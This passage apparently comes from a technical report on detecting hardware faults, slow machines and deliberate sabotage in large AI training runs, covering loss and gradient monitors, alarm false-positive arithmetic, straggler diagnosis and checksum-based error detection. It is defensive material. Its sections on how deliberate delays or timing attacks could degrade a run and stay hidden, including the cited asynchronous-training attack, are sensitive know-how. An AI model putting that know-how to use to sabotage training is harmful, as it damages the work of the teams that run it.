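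Everything else requires a tolerance, and a single value for the whole model works badly. Zhou and colleagues point out that a difference of 10⁻⁴ may be harmless in a model's raw output scores but a sign of a serious bug in the loss. When they removed the determinism controls from their system, it located 10 of 20 bugs as precisely as before with a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, and seven with 10⁻³.

*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a comparison tool that sets its tolerances by measuring how much results change after small disturbances. The tool detected 11 of the same 20 bugs. The comparison favors *OpGuard* because engineers had used it to diagnose these bugs. Still, the missed cases show a limit. The race condition that took five days of work first changed the loss by only 0.00001, when the loss was above 4.

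To set a tolerance, the investigator should run the same step repeatedly on healthy machines, starting from the same checkpoint and using the same layout as the suspect run, and measure the normal variation in each quantity separately. Running one step is better than running hundreds, because harmless differences grow as training continues.

The tolerance also has to allow for the number of comparisons. Suppose an investigator checks 1,000 quantities and flags any that differ by more than three standard deviations. If healthy variation follows a normal distribution, 0.27% of the quantities will exceed that limit by chance, or about 2.7 false alarms each time all 1,000 are checked. Reducing this to one false alarm per hundred such checks requires a limit of about 4.4 standard deviations. A few healthy runs can't reliably show how often such large deviations occur, so a single alarm is a reason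 to repeat the comparison, preferably with the work moved to a different GPU.

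## Watching the loss curve and gradient norms

Engineers usually replay a training step because they see an odd shape in the loss or gradient-norm curves. Training teams already record these curves, and doing so adds almost no overhead. Some faults show up in them, but most don't, and healthy runs produce odd shapes too.

### What each signal measures

The loss is an average over every token in the batch, so a few ruined predictions barely move it. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models, trained on 33.6 million tokens per step at a loss of about 0.9. If a fault ruined the predictions for one sequence of 8,192 tokens, their loss might rise to 12, about what blind guessing among 160,000 possible tokens would give. The average would then rise by 11.1 × 8,192 / 33.6 million ≈ 0.003. That model's loss normally fluctuated by about 0.012, judging by a one-step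 jump from 0.89 to 1.07 that counted as 15 times the usual fluctuation. A corrupted gradient also can't affect the loss until the next step, because the software computes the loss before the backward pass begins.

The gradient norm changes in the same step as the fault, before the bad gradient reaches the parameters. But in experiments by Altenbernd and colleagues, it jumped only for faults in the backward pass. If a check finds a NaN or infinity, something has almost certainly gone wrong, but these checks can't detect a wrong value that is finite.

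Attention logits are the scores that compare each token's query with other tokens' keys, before the softmax function turns them into proportions. In healthy training, the largest logit changes smoothly. When Altenbernd and colleagues flipped some of the higher exponent bits in the kernel that computes these scores, the largest logit jumped to between 3,000 and 3 × 10²⁰. They consider such a jump strong evidence of corruption, because even an unusually large parameter update would not cause it, but none of the other 14 kernels they tested produced one.

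Adam's running averages keep a trace of a bad gradient after the gradient is gone. In the earlier worked example, a gradient 1,000 times too large affected *v* for about 210 steps, so even a check every 100 steps could detect it. Adam keeps two averages for each parameter, so a practical monitor has to reduce them to a few summary values.

A fault's effect depends on whether it occurs in the forward or backward pass. Some of the forward faults that Altenbernd and colleagues injected caused a small spike in the loss that disappeared immediately. Backward faults caused an immediate jump in the parameter updates. The loss climbed over the following steps, then fell and settled slightly above its old level. Longer faults raised the loss further and slowed its recovery.

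A slow drift is harder to interpret because healthy runs drift too. In *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an earlier model from the same team, the gradient norm rose until halfway through training and then fell. Monitoring the loss or activation sizes can also miss some faults entirely, including errors in queries and keys. Xia and colleagues found that these are among the forward-pass errors that do the most lasting damage.

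### Setting an alarm

To count spikes, both K2 reports compare the loss *y* with its recent history:

*z* = (*y* − *median*) / (1.4826 × *MAD*)

The running median covers a trailing window of 1% of the run. MAD is the median distance between the running median and the losses in that window, and the factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. A step with *z* above 5 counts as a spike.

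This works well for sudden jumps because a few extreme values hardly change a median. It is much worse at detecting a lasting offset. With a normal fluctuation of 0.012, an offset below about 0.06 never reaches the limit. A larger one triggers the alarm at first but becomes the new baseline once it fills half the window, which takes about 1,050 steps in a run of 210,000.

The live monitor in *K2-Horizon* uses fixed limits instead. Every half hour, it examines the last 35 minutes of training. It restarts the run from a checkpoint if the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeded 1.2 at least once. It only notifies the engineers if the loss stayed above 0.95 for five steps in a row and exceeded 0.99 at least once. These rules sensibly ignore single noisy steps, but a permanent rise from 0.88 to 0.94 would trigger neither. Fixed limits also need adjusting when the data change.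 The average loss rose from 0.88 at the end of the first training phase to 1.10 at the start of the second, which used a new data mixture and a fresh optimizer state.

### How much these signals miss

Zheng and colleagues tested several monitors on confirmed defective GPUs and on faults they injected by changing values during training. One monitor, developed by Yi He and colleagues (2023), checks whether certain running averages stay within calculated limits.

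| Monitor | Real defective GPUs flagged | Injected faults flagged | Average delay, injected faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 25% (loss or gradient norm) | 16% | 127 steps |
| Gradient norm | 25% (loss or gradient norm) | 17% | 109 steps |
| He and colleagues' limits | 50% | 33% | 25 steps |

The 25% figure may be too high for defective GPUs in general. ByteDance's diagnosis system starts when a job behaves abnormally, so a GPU that never caused a visible problem was less likely to be on the list.

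The delays matter because the run keeps saving checkpoints. A 127-step delay lasts 42 minutes at 20 seconds per step. *K2-Horizon*'s system saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, so there is roughly an even chance that it would save one between the fault and the alarm. Going back to the latest checkpoint would then restore the damage.

Of the 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues detected, 15 caused no visible training failure. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the visible share runs from about 4% to 41%, which includes Zheng and colleagues' 25%. But a single incident can cause pronounced spikes in both the loss and the gradient norm, as happened in one job on around 10,000 GPUs.

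To show how training masks errors, Zheng and colleagues also randomly changed 10% of tensor values by either 1% or 10% and compared the run with an unmodified one over about 6,000 steps. At first, the loss differed by less than 0.1 (under 5%), and the difference became harder to see as training continued.

Arithmetic partly explains this. If the terms in a sum vary randomly in sign, changing a tenth of them by 1% alters the total by about 1% × √0.1 ≈ 0.3%. Rounding a number to bfloat16 can change it by up to 0.4%, so the injected error is no larger than one the training already tolerates. The 10% changes produce an error of about 3%, well above rounding error. Even then, the researchers could measure the effect only by comparing against a clean run, which an engineer watching a production run doesn't have.

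The loss can also stay normal while a model temporarily loses abilities. During one stage of training, *K2-Horizon*'s 3.7-billion-parameter model dropped about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, and 15 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The loss did not spike, and both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested. Nothing links this drop to faulty hardware, but it shows that regular ability tests can reveal changes that the loss curve does not.

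### Monitoring the optimizer

The method of He et al. checks Adam-style averages of past gradients and the running variances that some normalization layers keep. If one exceeds a mathematically derived limit, the method raises an alarm and reruns the most recent training steps. *Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators* (2023), a University of Chicago thesis on the same problem, lists failure to converge, low accuracy, numerical errors and crashes among the effects of hardware failures on training.

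If the training code clips the gradient norm to 1, no element of the gradient can exceed 1, and neither can *m*, which is an average of such elements. A value of *m* above 1 therefore proves that something went wrong after clipping. But many faults stay within this limit. In the earlier clipping example, a corrupted element of 100 became 1, which was still 100,000 times its usual size, yet with β₁ = 0.9 it adds only 0.1 to *m*. The other half of the method is of little use for most large language models, because their normalization layers compute fresh statistics for each token and keep no running variance.

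Altenbernd and colleagues object that gradients in language-model training can be extremely large without any fault, which makes the limits hard to justify. They also point out that the method repeats steps for harmless errors. Their own detector looks at how far the optimizer is about to move the parameters. For each group of parameters, it computes the root-mean-square size of the update, and *R* is the largest of these values. It flags a step when

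|*R*ₜ − *R*ₜ₋₁| > μ / (α√Δ*G*)

Here μ is the average change in *R* from one step to the next during the warm-up at the start of training, Δ*G* is the rise in the unclipped gradient norm since the previous step, and α sets the sensitivity. With the chosen α = 0.05, the limit on the change in *R* is 20μ/√Δ*G*. If the gradient norm rises by 100, the detector flags the step when *R* changes by more than 2μ. If the norm rises by only 0.04, *R* has to change by more than 100μ. If the norm falls or stays the same, Δ*G* is zero and the detector flags nothing, so it can't catch a fault that only shrinks gradients. A separate rule flags every step whose gradient norm is infinite or NaN.

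When the detector flags a step, the system computes it again from the same data and model state. If the second result matches the first, the large update was probably genuine and training continues. If it differs, the system keeps the new result. The extra calculations slowed training by about 1%. With this setting, the detector raised no false alarms in the fault-free runs, and recomputation brought the final loss back to normal.

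These results come from favorable conditions, since the researchers trained small models on one GPU and switched the faults off during recomputation. A real defective GPU might make the same mistake twice. Altenbernd and colleagues expect the recomputed result to differ because the GPU schedules its work differently each time, but some of ByteDance's GPUs failed in every replay. Repeating the step on another GPU is safer.

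Xia and colleagues later tested Altenbernd and colleagues' detector on their Llama 3.2 1B model. With ten corrupted values at a time, neither a loss-spike monitor nor a NaN check reduced the final loss gap of 0.0172, but the detector reduced it to 0.0108. With 100,000 corrupted values at a time, unprotected training broke down, the loss-spike monitor left a gap of 0.115, and the detector left a gap of 0.005. However, the detector slowed training by 12% in these tests, which Xia and colleagues ran to compare it with their own competing method.

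### Ordinary causes of spikes

Spikes are common in large runs. *K2-Horizon* counts 376 spike episodes in the 450,000-step main training of its largest model. Of these, 222 occurred in stretches of training that the team later discarded by going back to a checkpoint, so an investigator who examined only the final loss curve would miss more than half of them. *K2-Horizon* does not establish what caused most of the spikes. Some could have come from hardware, but several well-documented causes of spikes involve no fault.

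A high learning rate can cause spikes. *K2-V2*, whose learning rate fell during training, had the vast majority of its spikes in the first 40% of the run. In six *K2-Horizon* runs that kept the rate at its peak, only 43–67% of the spikes came that early, compared with 91% in the one run with a falling rate. The *K2-Horizon* team suspects that the constant rate kept causing spikes. A chemistry project described in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) prevented spikes by greatly reducing the learning rate, but training was then slower and ended with a higher loss.

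Adam can also cause spikes by itself. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) examines seven spikes in a transformer with about 10 million parameters. Before each one, *v* shrank by about 0.1% per step, the rate at which it decays when new gradients add almost nothing. Adam divides by √*v*, so its updates grow as *v* shrinks. After 1,000 such steps, *v* is down to 37% of its old value and the same gradient produces an update 1.65 times as large. Eventually the updates become too large for the local shape of the loss surface, and the loss jumps. Lowering β₂ reduced the spikes because *v* then adapted faster.

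This suggests a way to tell an Adam spike from a corrupted gradient, though nobody seems to have tested it. *v* should decline for a long time before an Adam spike, but a corrupted gradient can make *v* jump without that decline.

Planned changes to training can have a similar effect. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on changing the batch size during training, reports spikes when the batch size increased. The learning rate rose at the same time, while *v* still reflected the old gradients for a few steps. Engineers can check for this cause by comparing the time of the spike with the training schedule.

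Low-precision formats cause problems that build up over time. Anand and Su (2025), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, describe nearly a thousand training runs in formats where small blocks of numbers share a scale factor. Training eventually became unstable with every combination of these formats, especially in larger models that trained for longer. Rounding biased the gradients in a consistent direction, and in nearly all the language models the gradient norm grew out of control before the loss spiked.

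*K2-Horizon*, which used bfloat16 for most calculations, found no such early warning. A raised gradient norm predicted a spike only in the ten steps before it, and the team thinks this rise may already be part of the spike. A long climb in the norm is therefore a reason to check the number format, but the absence of one rules out very little.

Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, studied runs that looked healthy for most of training and then failed permanently. They traced the failures to the final layer, which gives each possible next token a score, called an output logit. Adam can slowly push all these scores up or down together. This is harmless in exact arithmetic, because only the differences between scores affect the predictions, but rounding can erase those differences. If two tokens have scores of 3 and 4 and the drift adds 256 to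 both, the scores should become 259 and 260. Neighboring bfloat16 numbers are 2 apart in this range, so both are stored as 260. The second token should be 2.7 times as likely as the first, but the model now gives them equal probability.

In Chen and colleagues' tests, lower precision in the final layer made the failure happen earlier, while float32 prevented it for as long as they trained. They used high learning rates so that small models would show the spikes seen in larger ones.

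### Rerunning with the same data and with different data

Unusual data can also cause a spike, and reruns can test for this. The first rerun should start from a checkpoint before the spike and use the same batches. If the spike comes back at the same step, a one-off hardware error is unlikely. The cause could be the data, the settings, a repeatable bug, a checkpoint that was already damaged, or a GPU that always fails on those inputs. Rerunning on other GPUs tests the last possibility. If the spike disappears in a deterministic run, something outside the recorded inputs must have changed, and an intermittent hardware fault becomes a leading explanation. ByteDance's engineers began to suspect such a fault when the loss spiked in two runs from the same checkpoint but not in the next two.

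The second rerun starts from the same checkpoint with different batches. If the spike still appears, the original batches did not cause it, and the problem is more likely in the model's parameters, the optimizer state or the learning rate. If the spike disappears, the original batches probably contributed, but a defective GPU could still be at fault, because many fail only on certain inputs.

Google's team dealt with roughly 20 spikes while training its PaLM model in 2022. According to *COPUS*, they restarted from about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batch that had triggered it, which got the run past the spikes. Such a restart can't identify the cause on its own, because it removes the suspect data and also gives an intermittent fault a chance not to recur.

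More recent experiments suggest that data alone rarely explain spikes. When Chen and colleagues skipped the triggering batches and restored an earlier optimizer state, new spikes came later. The chemistry project had spikes with several random orderings of its data. In both cases, the model or its optimizer had apparently reached a state in which many batches could set off a spike.

*K2-Horizon* shows how hard it can be to interpret a rerun. Near step 199,555, the loss of the largest model jumped from about 0.9 to 18. The system restarted the run ten times from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. After the engineers rolled back further, to step 196,000, the run passed the same point without trouble. It got stuck again about 1,000 steps later, and the system restarted it more than forty times from one checkpoint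 before another deeper rollback helped.

The repeated spikes suggest that something in the saved state caused them, perhaps in combination with the data that followed. But a deterministic replay from step 196,000 with the same data should have recreated the same state at step 199,500, and the same spike. Small rounding differences may have been enough for the replay to avoid the spike, or a fault may have damaged the original run between the two checkpoints. Without bitwise determinism, both explanations would produce the same curves.

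### What an alarm is worth

Even a monitor that is rarely wrong will give mostly false alarms if real faults are rarer still. Suppose a run lasts 100,000 steps and five of them contain a real fault. Five is realistic, because at 20 seconds per step the run takes 23 days, and the rates Meta and ByteDance reported imply about three to five incidents in that time on 16,384 GPUs.

For the false-alarm rate, take the forward-pass checks in Xia and colleagues' protection scheme. They raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps, or 0.061%, and caught 63–71% of injected forward-pass faults. If a similar monitor catches 60% of the faults in the 100,000-step run:

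False alarms: 99,995 × 0.00061 ≈ 61

Real faults caught: 5 × 0.6 = 3

Share of alarms that are real: 3/64 ≈ 5%

Just over 1% of alarms would be real if the false-alarm rate stayed the same but coverage were 17%, as Zheng and colleagues measured for the gradient norm. For half the alarms to be real at 60% coverage, the monitor could raise only three false alarms in the whole run, or about one every 33,000 steps. The estimate of 61 false alarms is very uncertain (95% interval about 2 to 340) because it rests on a single false alarm.

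The 5% is close to Google's production figure for Gemini 2.5, where 6% of the repeated steps involved a real hardware error.

Whether it is acceptable for only 5% of alarms to be real faults depends on how alarms are handled. Automatically recomputing the 64 flagged steps takes about 21 minutes, which is negligible in a 23-day run. If an engineer spent a day on each alarm, finding the three faults would take 64 working days. Either way, the two faults that raised no alarm would remain in the run.

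## Watching for slow machines and added delays

A slow machine usually wastes time without changing any numbers. Its timing still matters to an investigation because a few hardware faults and software bugs affect both speed and results, and someone could slow a run down on purpose.

### Why one slow GPU delays thousands

In synchronous training, the all-reduce can't finish until every replica has delivered its gradient, so each step takes as long as its slowest participant, called a straggler. Suppose a run on 10,000 GPUs normally takes 20 seconds per step, nearly all of it computation, and one machine with eight GPUs starts to take 20% longer. Every step now takes 24 seconds. In a week, the cluster completes 25,200 steps instead of 30,240, which wastes 280,000 (one sixth) of its 1.68 million GPU-hours. Healthy GPUs waiting for the slow machine account for all but 224 of those wasted hours.

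Replacing the machine means stopping the run. If the restart takes half an hour, including repeated steps, it wastes 5,000 GPU-hours, and the faster steps make up for that in three hours. But a slowdown that goes away after ten minutes wastes fewer than 300 GPU-hours, so waiting is better. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) describes similar rules at Amazon. If a job slows by 20% or more, the system restarts it at once with a replacement machine. If it slows by around 10%, the system waits for the next checkpoint before replacing the machine. If the job hasn't slowed measurably, the system only monitors the suspect machine more closely.

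### How often jobs slow down, and why

Slow machines were rarely the main cause of slow training jobs at ByteDance. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, examined 3,079 training jobs from the first five months of 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs. They estimated how fast each job would have run if equivalent operations had all taken the same time. They found that 42.5% of jobs were at least 10% slower than estimated, and that stragglers wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours. The slowest 3% of GPUs caused more than half of the delay in only 1.7% of the slow jobs. However, those jobs took 3.04 times as long as estimated, compared with an average of 1.28.

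The usual cause was an uneven division of work. The last pipeline stage computes a score for every possible next token on top of its ordinary layers, and it caused most of the delay in 39.3% of jobs. Uneven text lengths affected 21.4% of jobs. Attention computation grows with the square of a text's length, so one text of 32,000 tokens needs 32 times as much of it as 32 texts of 1,000 tokens. Python's garbage collection, which clears unused memory, also pauses machines for hundreds of milliseconds, at different times on different machines. Running it on all machines at the same step sped up one job by 12.6%.

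The 1.7% figure may understate the role of bad hardware. Lin and colleagues could analyze only 38.2% of the jobs (56.4% of the GPU-hours), and they excluded any job that had restarted more than 15 times, which probably removed a disproportionate share of the jobs with the worst machines.

In *GREYHOUND*, Wu, Wang and colleagues found a different pattern on a shared cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs. They ran small test jobs across the cluster. Of the 392 jobs that each ran on one machine, only six slowed down, four because other programs were competing for the processor and two because a GPU had degraded. Of the 107 jobs that each ran on four machines, 43 slowed down, all but one because of network congestion. They also examined 27 real jobs that used 512 to 1,024 GPUs. Sixteen had slowdowns, and the average delay was 34.59%. With so few jobs, the 95% interval for the share affected is wide,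 from about 39% to 78%.

The clusters differ, since ByteDance's is reserved for training and has spare network capacity. The methods differ too. Wu and colleagues look for changes in speed during a job, but most steps of a slow ByteDance job were slow by about the same amount. Their method would miss a job that is equally slow from start to finish. Lin and colleagues make this criticism of *Falcon* (2024), an earlier paper by the *GREYHOUND* team.

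*ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tencent job on 4,096 GPUs in which spikes in step time wasted 23,758 GPU-hours, 7% of the total. Another 2026 study, at Amazon, measured a GPU at 50 °C running at 1.93 GHz and one at 77 °C that had slowed to 1.38 GHz to avoid overheating. A calculation limited by clock speed would take 40% longer on the hotter GPU. In another Amazon case, a network adapter failed and the communication library sent its traffic through a different GPU's adapter. No hardware alarm went off, but each step slowed from 8.4 to 8.7 seconds.

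### Finding the slow part

Total step time shows that something is slow but not where, because all the machines finish each step together. Some teams don't record it. On the 504-GPU cluster described in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), operators had no timings for individual steps and noticed slow machines only when one training session ran at a different speed from another.

The simplest way to find a straggler is to compare the same operation across replicas. In one Tencent job on about 4,000 GPUs, the step time rose from 4 seconds to more than 200. Attention normally took 6 to 16 milliseconds, but in two neighboring replicas it took more than 2,000. The attention calculation involved no communication, so the network couldn't be the cause. Training returned to normal speed once engineers removed the slow machines.

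Communication is harder to time because the measured duration includes waiting for other GPUs. Suppose three GPUs reach the all-reduce 10 seconds into a step, a fourth reaches it at 12 seconds, and all four finish at 12.5. The first three record 2.5 seconds of communication and the fourth only 0.5, so the GPU that caused the delay appears to have the fastest network. Lin and colleagues therefore subtract the latest start time from the end time. This gives a transfer time of 0.5 seconds for all four GPUs, but it works only if the machines' clocks agree.

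Mistaking slow computation for a network fault can send engineers to the wrong repair. When a Tencent job on about 10,000 GPUs slowed from 30 to 90 seconds per step, the monitoring system reported a network port down on one machine, and the operations team scheduled a network repair. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues found that eight GPUs were taking 5.7 times as long as average on computation alone, while communication in the GPUs' group looked unusually short. Replacing the affected machines restored the speed.

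A slow operation matters only if other work has to wait for it. To measure this, Lin and colleagues simulate the job without the delay. Their program takes the recorded start and end times and works out which operations depend on which. It then gives each operation a typical duration and recalculates how long the job would take. The share of the delay that a suspect machine caused is

(*T* − *T*_fixed) / (*T* − *T*_ideal)

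where *T* is the simulated time with the recorded durations, *T*_fixed the time with only the suspect machine corrected, and *T*_ideal the time with everything corrected. If a 24-second step would take 20.4 seconds with one machine corrected and 20 seconds with all of them corrected, that machine caused 3.6/4 = 90% of the delay. As a test, the researchers slowed one GPU on purpose. The job took 1.16, 1.40 and 2.03 times as long as normal, and the simulator estimated 1.21, 1.42 and 1.98.

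Automatic comparisons still miss some slow machines. In a Tencent job that trained on images and text, one GPU took 1.9 times as long as its peers in the backward pass, but no automatic alarm went off. Differences in image shape alone could make times vary by a factor of two to three. False alarms are also common. Amazon's checks flagged 12.4% of healthy samples and missed 7.8% of bad ones. At those rates, if 10 of 1,250 machines were slow, the checks would flag about 9 of them along with 154 healthy machines. A flagged machine therefore needs a further test, which takes one to two hours at Amazon.

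### When timing changes the numbers

A delay in synchronous training doesn't change any bits of the result if the software is correct and adds numbers in a fixed order, because the all-reduce waits for the late gradient and then computes the same sum. There are several exceptions.

If the order of additions isn't fixed, a delay can change the last digits of a sum. A race condition can do more damage. For example, a program might read a block of memory without checking that new data has arrived. On a fast network the data always gets there first, but on a slow one the program reads old numbers.

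Measuring timing can disturb a run. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues ran an NVIDIA profiler, which records what the GPU is doing and when, throughout training. A job on 8 GPUs produced NaN at step 10, and one on 32 GPUs froze. Neither happened without the profiler. The researchers blame interference from the profiler, though it may also have exposed a timing bug that was already there. When Zheng and colleagues added heavy recording to defective GPUs, they also saw NaNs that had not occurred in the original run. An error seen under a profiler may therefore not be the one that damaged the original run. Tencent's own timing system slows training by less than 2%, so engineers can leave it on from the start.

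Delays also affect the result if the training system doesn't wait for every machine. Some proposed systems drop the gradients of slow machines, so delays affect which data the model learns from. In asynchronous training, each worker updates the shared parameters whenever it is ready, so it may use a stale gradient, one computed from parameters that have since changed. For example, a model with one parameter θ and a loss of θ²/2 has a gradient of θ. With θ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.6, the first update gives 0.4. A fresh gradient then gives 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.16, but a stale one gives 0.4 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2, which overshoots the minimum at zero.

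An attacker can exploit this without touching the data or the training code. In *Game of Threads*, Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues (2020) trained a small image classifier asynchronously and controlled only when each worker ran. They could reduce a trained model to the accuracy of an untrained one, or make it choose a particular label up to about 40% of the time instead of the normal 10%. Filtering out bad gradients is difficult in this setting because the noise from delays makes honest gradients harder to distinguish from malicious ones (*Zeno++*, 2019). Large language models are mostly safe from this attack because their developers generally train them synchronously.

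Hardware can also be both slow and wrong, like the ByteDance GPU that failed at float64 multiplication and ran it 50 times slower. It also made float32 errors in every input range tested, but Zheng and colleagues report the slowdown only for float64. Their other defective GPUs ran at normal clock speeds, so normal speed doesn't show that a GPU computes correctly.

### What a deliberate delay would look like

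No one has publicly documented a case of someone sabotaging an AI training run by secretly slowing it down. The ByteDance case comes closest, but the stopped and frozen programs that Tian Keyu admitted to were easy to notice. The South China Morning Post reports that the company also alleged code tampering, but the allegation as reported is too general to count as evidence of hidden delays.

Investigators therefore have no real example of deliberate delay to compare with. The table compares the usual signs of ordinary causes, drawn mainly from the ByteDance and Amazon studies, with the probable signs of two kinds of deliberate delay.

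| Cause | What slows down | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Overheating | All computation on one GPU | High temperature, low clock speed |
| Bad cable or network adapter | Transfers over one link | Repeated transmissions, or traffic moved to another adapter |
| Uneven text lengths | Different replicas at different steps | Forward and backward passes slow down together |
| Uneven division of layers | The same pipeline stage in every replica | Present from the first step |
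| Garbage collection | The forward pass, on different machines at different steps | Pauses grow longer as the job continues |
| Deliberate wait added to the code | Any operation the attacker chooses | Idle GPU, normal temperature, delay appears wherever the altered code runs |
| Deliberate limit on clock speed | All computation on the chosen GPUs | Low clock speed at a normal temperature |

From timings alone, some innocent delays look very much like deliberate ones. In one Tencent job, a backward calculation that normally took 95 to 160 milliseconds took 6,303, and the GPU was idle for most of that time. The training logs linked the delay to the attention software, which was compiling code for an image shape it hadn't processed before. Restarts kept erasing the compiled code, so the delays came back.

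The most direct check is to record which function the CPU is running during the pause, as Tencent's system does continuously. A wait that someone added should appear in this record, unless the attacker has disguised it as ordinary work or altered the recording tool. However, a forgotten debugging pause would look the same as a malicious one.

Proof of intent has to come from something other than the failures themselves. The US Department of Justice describes a case outside AI in which Davis Lu planted code on an employer's network that locked out thousands of users when the company disabled Lu's account. Lu had named one program after a Chinese word for "sleep" or "lethargy" and another after the Japanese word for "destruction", and had searched online for ways to hide processes. The names and searches were much better evidence of intent than the failures were.

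A small, steady delay would be the hardest to notice. Slowing every step by 5% would add 2.7 days to a 54-day run. Before Amazon introduced its monitoring, step times varied by 20% from one run to the next, enough to hide such a delay. Afterward they varied by 1%, so a 5% delay would have been noticeable.

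## Checking the arithmetic with checksums and repeated computation

Loss curves and step times reveal a wrong number only if it has a visible effect. Engineers can also test the calculations directly during the run. Repeating every calculation would double the work, but engineers can check a matrix multiplication with much less computation, and training already repeats some other calculations to save memory.

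### Checking a multiplication by its sums

Huang and Abraham (1984), in *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations*, developed the method for computers with many processors. If *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), then their product *AB* has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93.

The same two sums can be calculated without using *AB*. The rows of *B* add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying *A* by this pair gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. In general,

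(*AB*)**1** = *A*(*B***1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so multiplying by it adds up each row. Columns work the same way. The columns of *A* add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying this pair by *B* gives 62 and 72, the column sums of *AB*.

If a fault changes the 50 to 54, the second row adds up to 97 instead of 93, and the second column to 76 instead of 72. The wrong entry is where that row and column cross, and subtracting the difference of 4 restores it to 50.

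*V-ABFT* describes a way to find the column from row sums alone. The method adds a second sum for each row, which counts the first entry once, the second twice and so on. For the second row, this weighted sum should be 43 + 2 × 50 = 143, but the fault raises it to 151. The weighted sum is off by 8 and the ordinary sum by 4, so the fault is in column 8/4 = 2.

Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes *n*³ multiplications and about as many additions, while the row check takes roughly 3*n*² operations. For *n* = 4,096, the check adds less than 0.1% to the arithmetic. The real overhead is higher because the GPU also has to move the numbers through memory.

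Several errors can cancel in the checksums. For example, adding 4 to the 19 and the 50 while subtracting 4 from the 22 and the 43 leaves every row and column sum correct. Huang and Abraham proved that a processor that computes 2*n* or more entries of an *n* × *n* result could always produce such a pattern, so they gave each processor only a few entries. An execution unit on a GPU usually computes a whole block of entries, so one faulty unit could produce errors that cancel, although random errors are unlikely to cancel exactly.

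Correction is less reliable than detection. If the first and third entries of a row are both 4 too high, the weighted sum is off by 16 and the ordinary sum by 8. The ratio is 2, so the method would change the second entry, even though that entry is correct. The faulty matrix unit at ByteDance mostly produced four wrong numbers in a row, so this kind of correction would have failed there.

### Why rounding hides faults in bfloat16

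The example uses whole numbers, so both calculations give exactly the same sums. In training, rounding makes the sums differ slightly even on a healthy GPU, so the check needs a tolerance.

In a row of 4,096 outputs between 1 and 2, rounding to bfloat16 typically changes each output by about 0.0023, because neighboring bfloat16 numbers in this range are 0.0078 apart. These errors partly cancel, leaving a mismatch of about √4,096 × 0.0023 ≈ 0.15 over the whole row. A fault that changes one output by 0.1 has a smaller effect than this normal mismatch. Float32 numbers are 65,536 times closer together, so rounding the outputs to float32 would produce a mismatch of about 0.000002.

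The standard formula for the tolerance also fails in bfloat16. It multiplies the number of terms in each sum by the format's relative precision, and is valid only if the product is at most 0.01. For 4,096 terms, Ma and colleagues calculate 0.0005 in float32 but 32 in bfloat16. When they used the formula in bfloat16 anyway, it raised false alarms on healthy servers.

They then trained in float32 on their 15 defective servers, and the check raised frequent alarms on only one. They suggest that the errors may have been too small to detect, that the check may have reduced the load that triggers errors, or that many errors occurred outside matrix multiplication. Float32 training may also have avoided circuits that fail in bfloat16.

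Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured the tolerance instead of deriving it. Khosla ran 20,000 healthy bfloat16 multiplications on one GPU, set a tolerance that should raise one false alarm per million multiplications, and then flipped single bits in finished products. The check caught 76% of exponent flips, short of the 90% target set before the experiment. It also caught 78% of sign flips and 5% of flips in the upper fraction bits, but none in the lowest three bits. Missing flips in those lowest bits matters little because fraction flips rarely harm training.

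An earlier version of the check compared one grand total per matrix instead of a sum for each row, and it missed all 1,800 samples with sign or fraction flips. Khosla's analysis also counted some of the most extreme errors as undetected at first, because testing whether a NaN mismatch is larger than the tolerance returns false. The software therefore has to check for NaN separately.

*V-ABFT* and Khosla report different effects of matrix size on error detection. In *V-ABFT*, the detection rate for flips in one of the lower exponent bits fell from 73% to 40% when the sums became four times longer, and to zero when the matrices also became larger in their other dimensions. Khosla made the sums 16 times longer and found no consistent change. The difference may come from how the tolerances were set. *V-ABFT* calculates its tolerance from a formula, and in bfloat16 this tolerance grew from 48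 to 158 times the actual rounding error as the matrices grew. Khosla measured the rounding error at each length, so the tolerance stayed close to it.

### Adding up the numbers before they are rounded

AEGIS, the detector that Lei and colleagues deployed at ByteDance, avoids most of the rounding error. The GPU adds up the products in float32 before rounding to bfloat16, and AEGIS calculates its checksum from the float32 totals while they are still on the chip.

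To measure the benefit, Lei and colleagues first recorded the normal float32 mismatch for each type of operation over 500 healthy training steps. They then injected errors of different sizes, with 100 trials per setting.

| Size of injected error, relative to the median float32 mismatch | Detected with bfloat16 sums | Detected with float32 sums |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 98% |
| 10 | 19% | 100% |
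| 100 | 62% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

With bfloat16 sums, an error had to be about 10,000 times larger to be detected equally reliably. *V-ABFT* supports this result, recommending a relative tolerance of 0.008 for finished bfloat16 outputs and about 0.000001 for a check before rounding, a ratio of about 8,000. In production, Lei and colleagues located no faults with bfloat16 sums, and they used float32 sums to find every fault they confirmed by checksum.

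The disadvantage is that engineers have to modify the multiplication kernel itself. A check on finished outputs can run as a separate program.

### Confirming alarms in idle time

Even a very low false-alarm rate can be too high for a large cluster. If 10,000 GPUs each perform 2,000 multiplications per step, a rate of one false alarm per million multiplications would produce 20 false alarms at every step.

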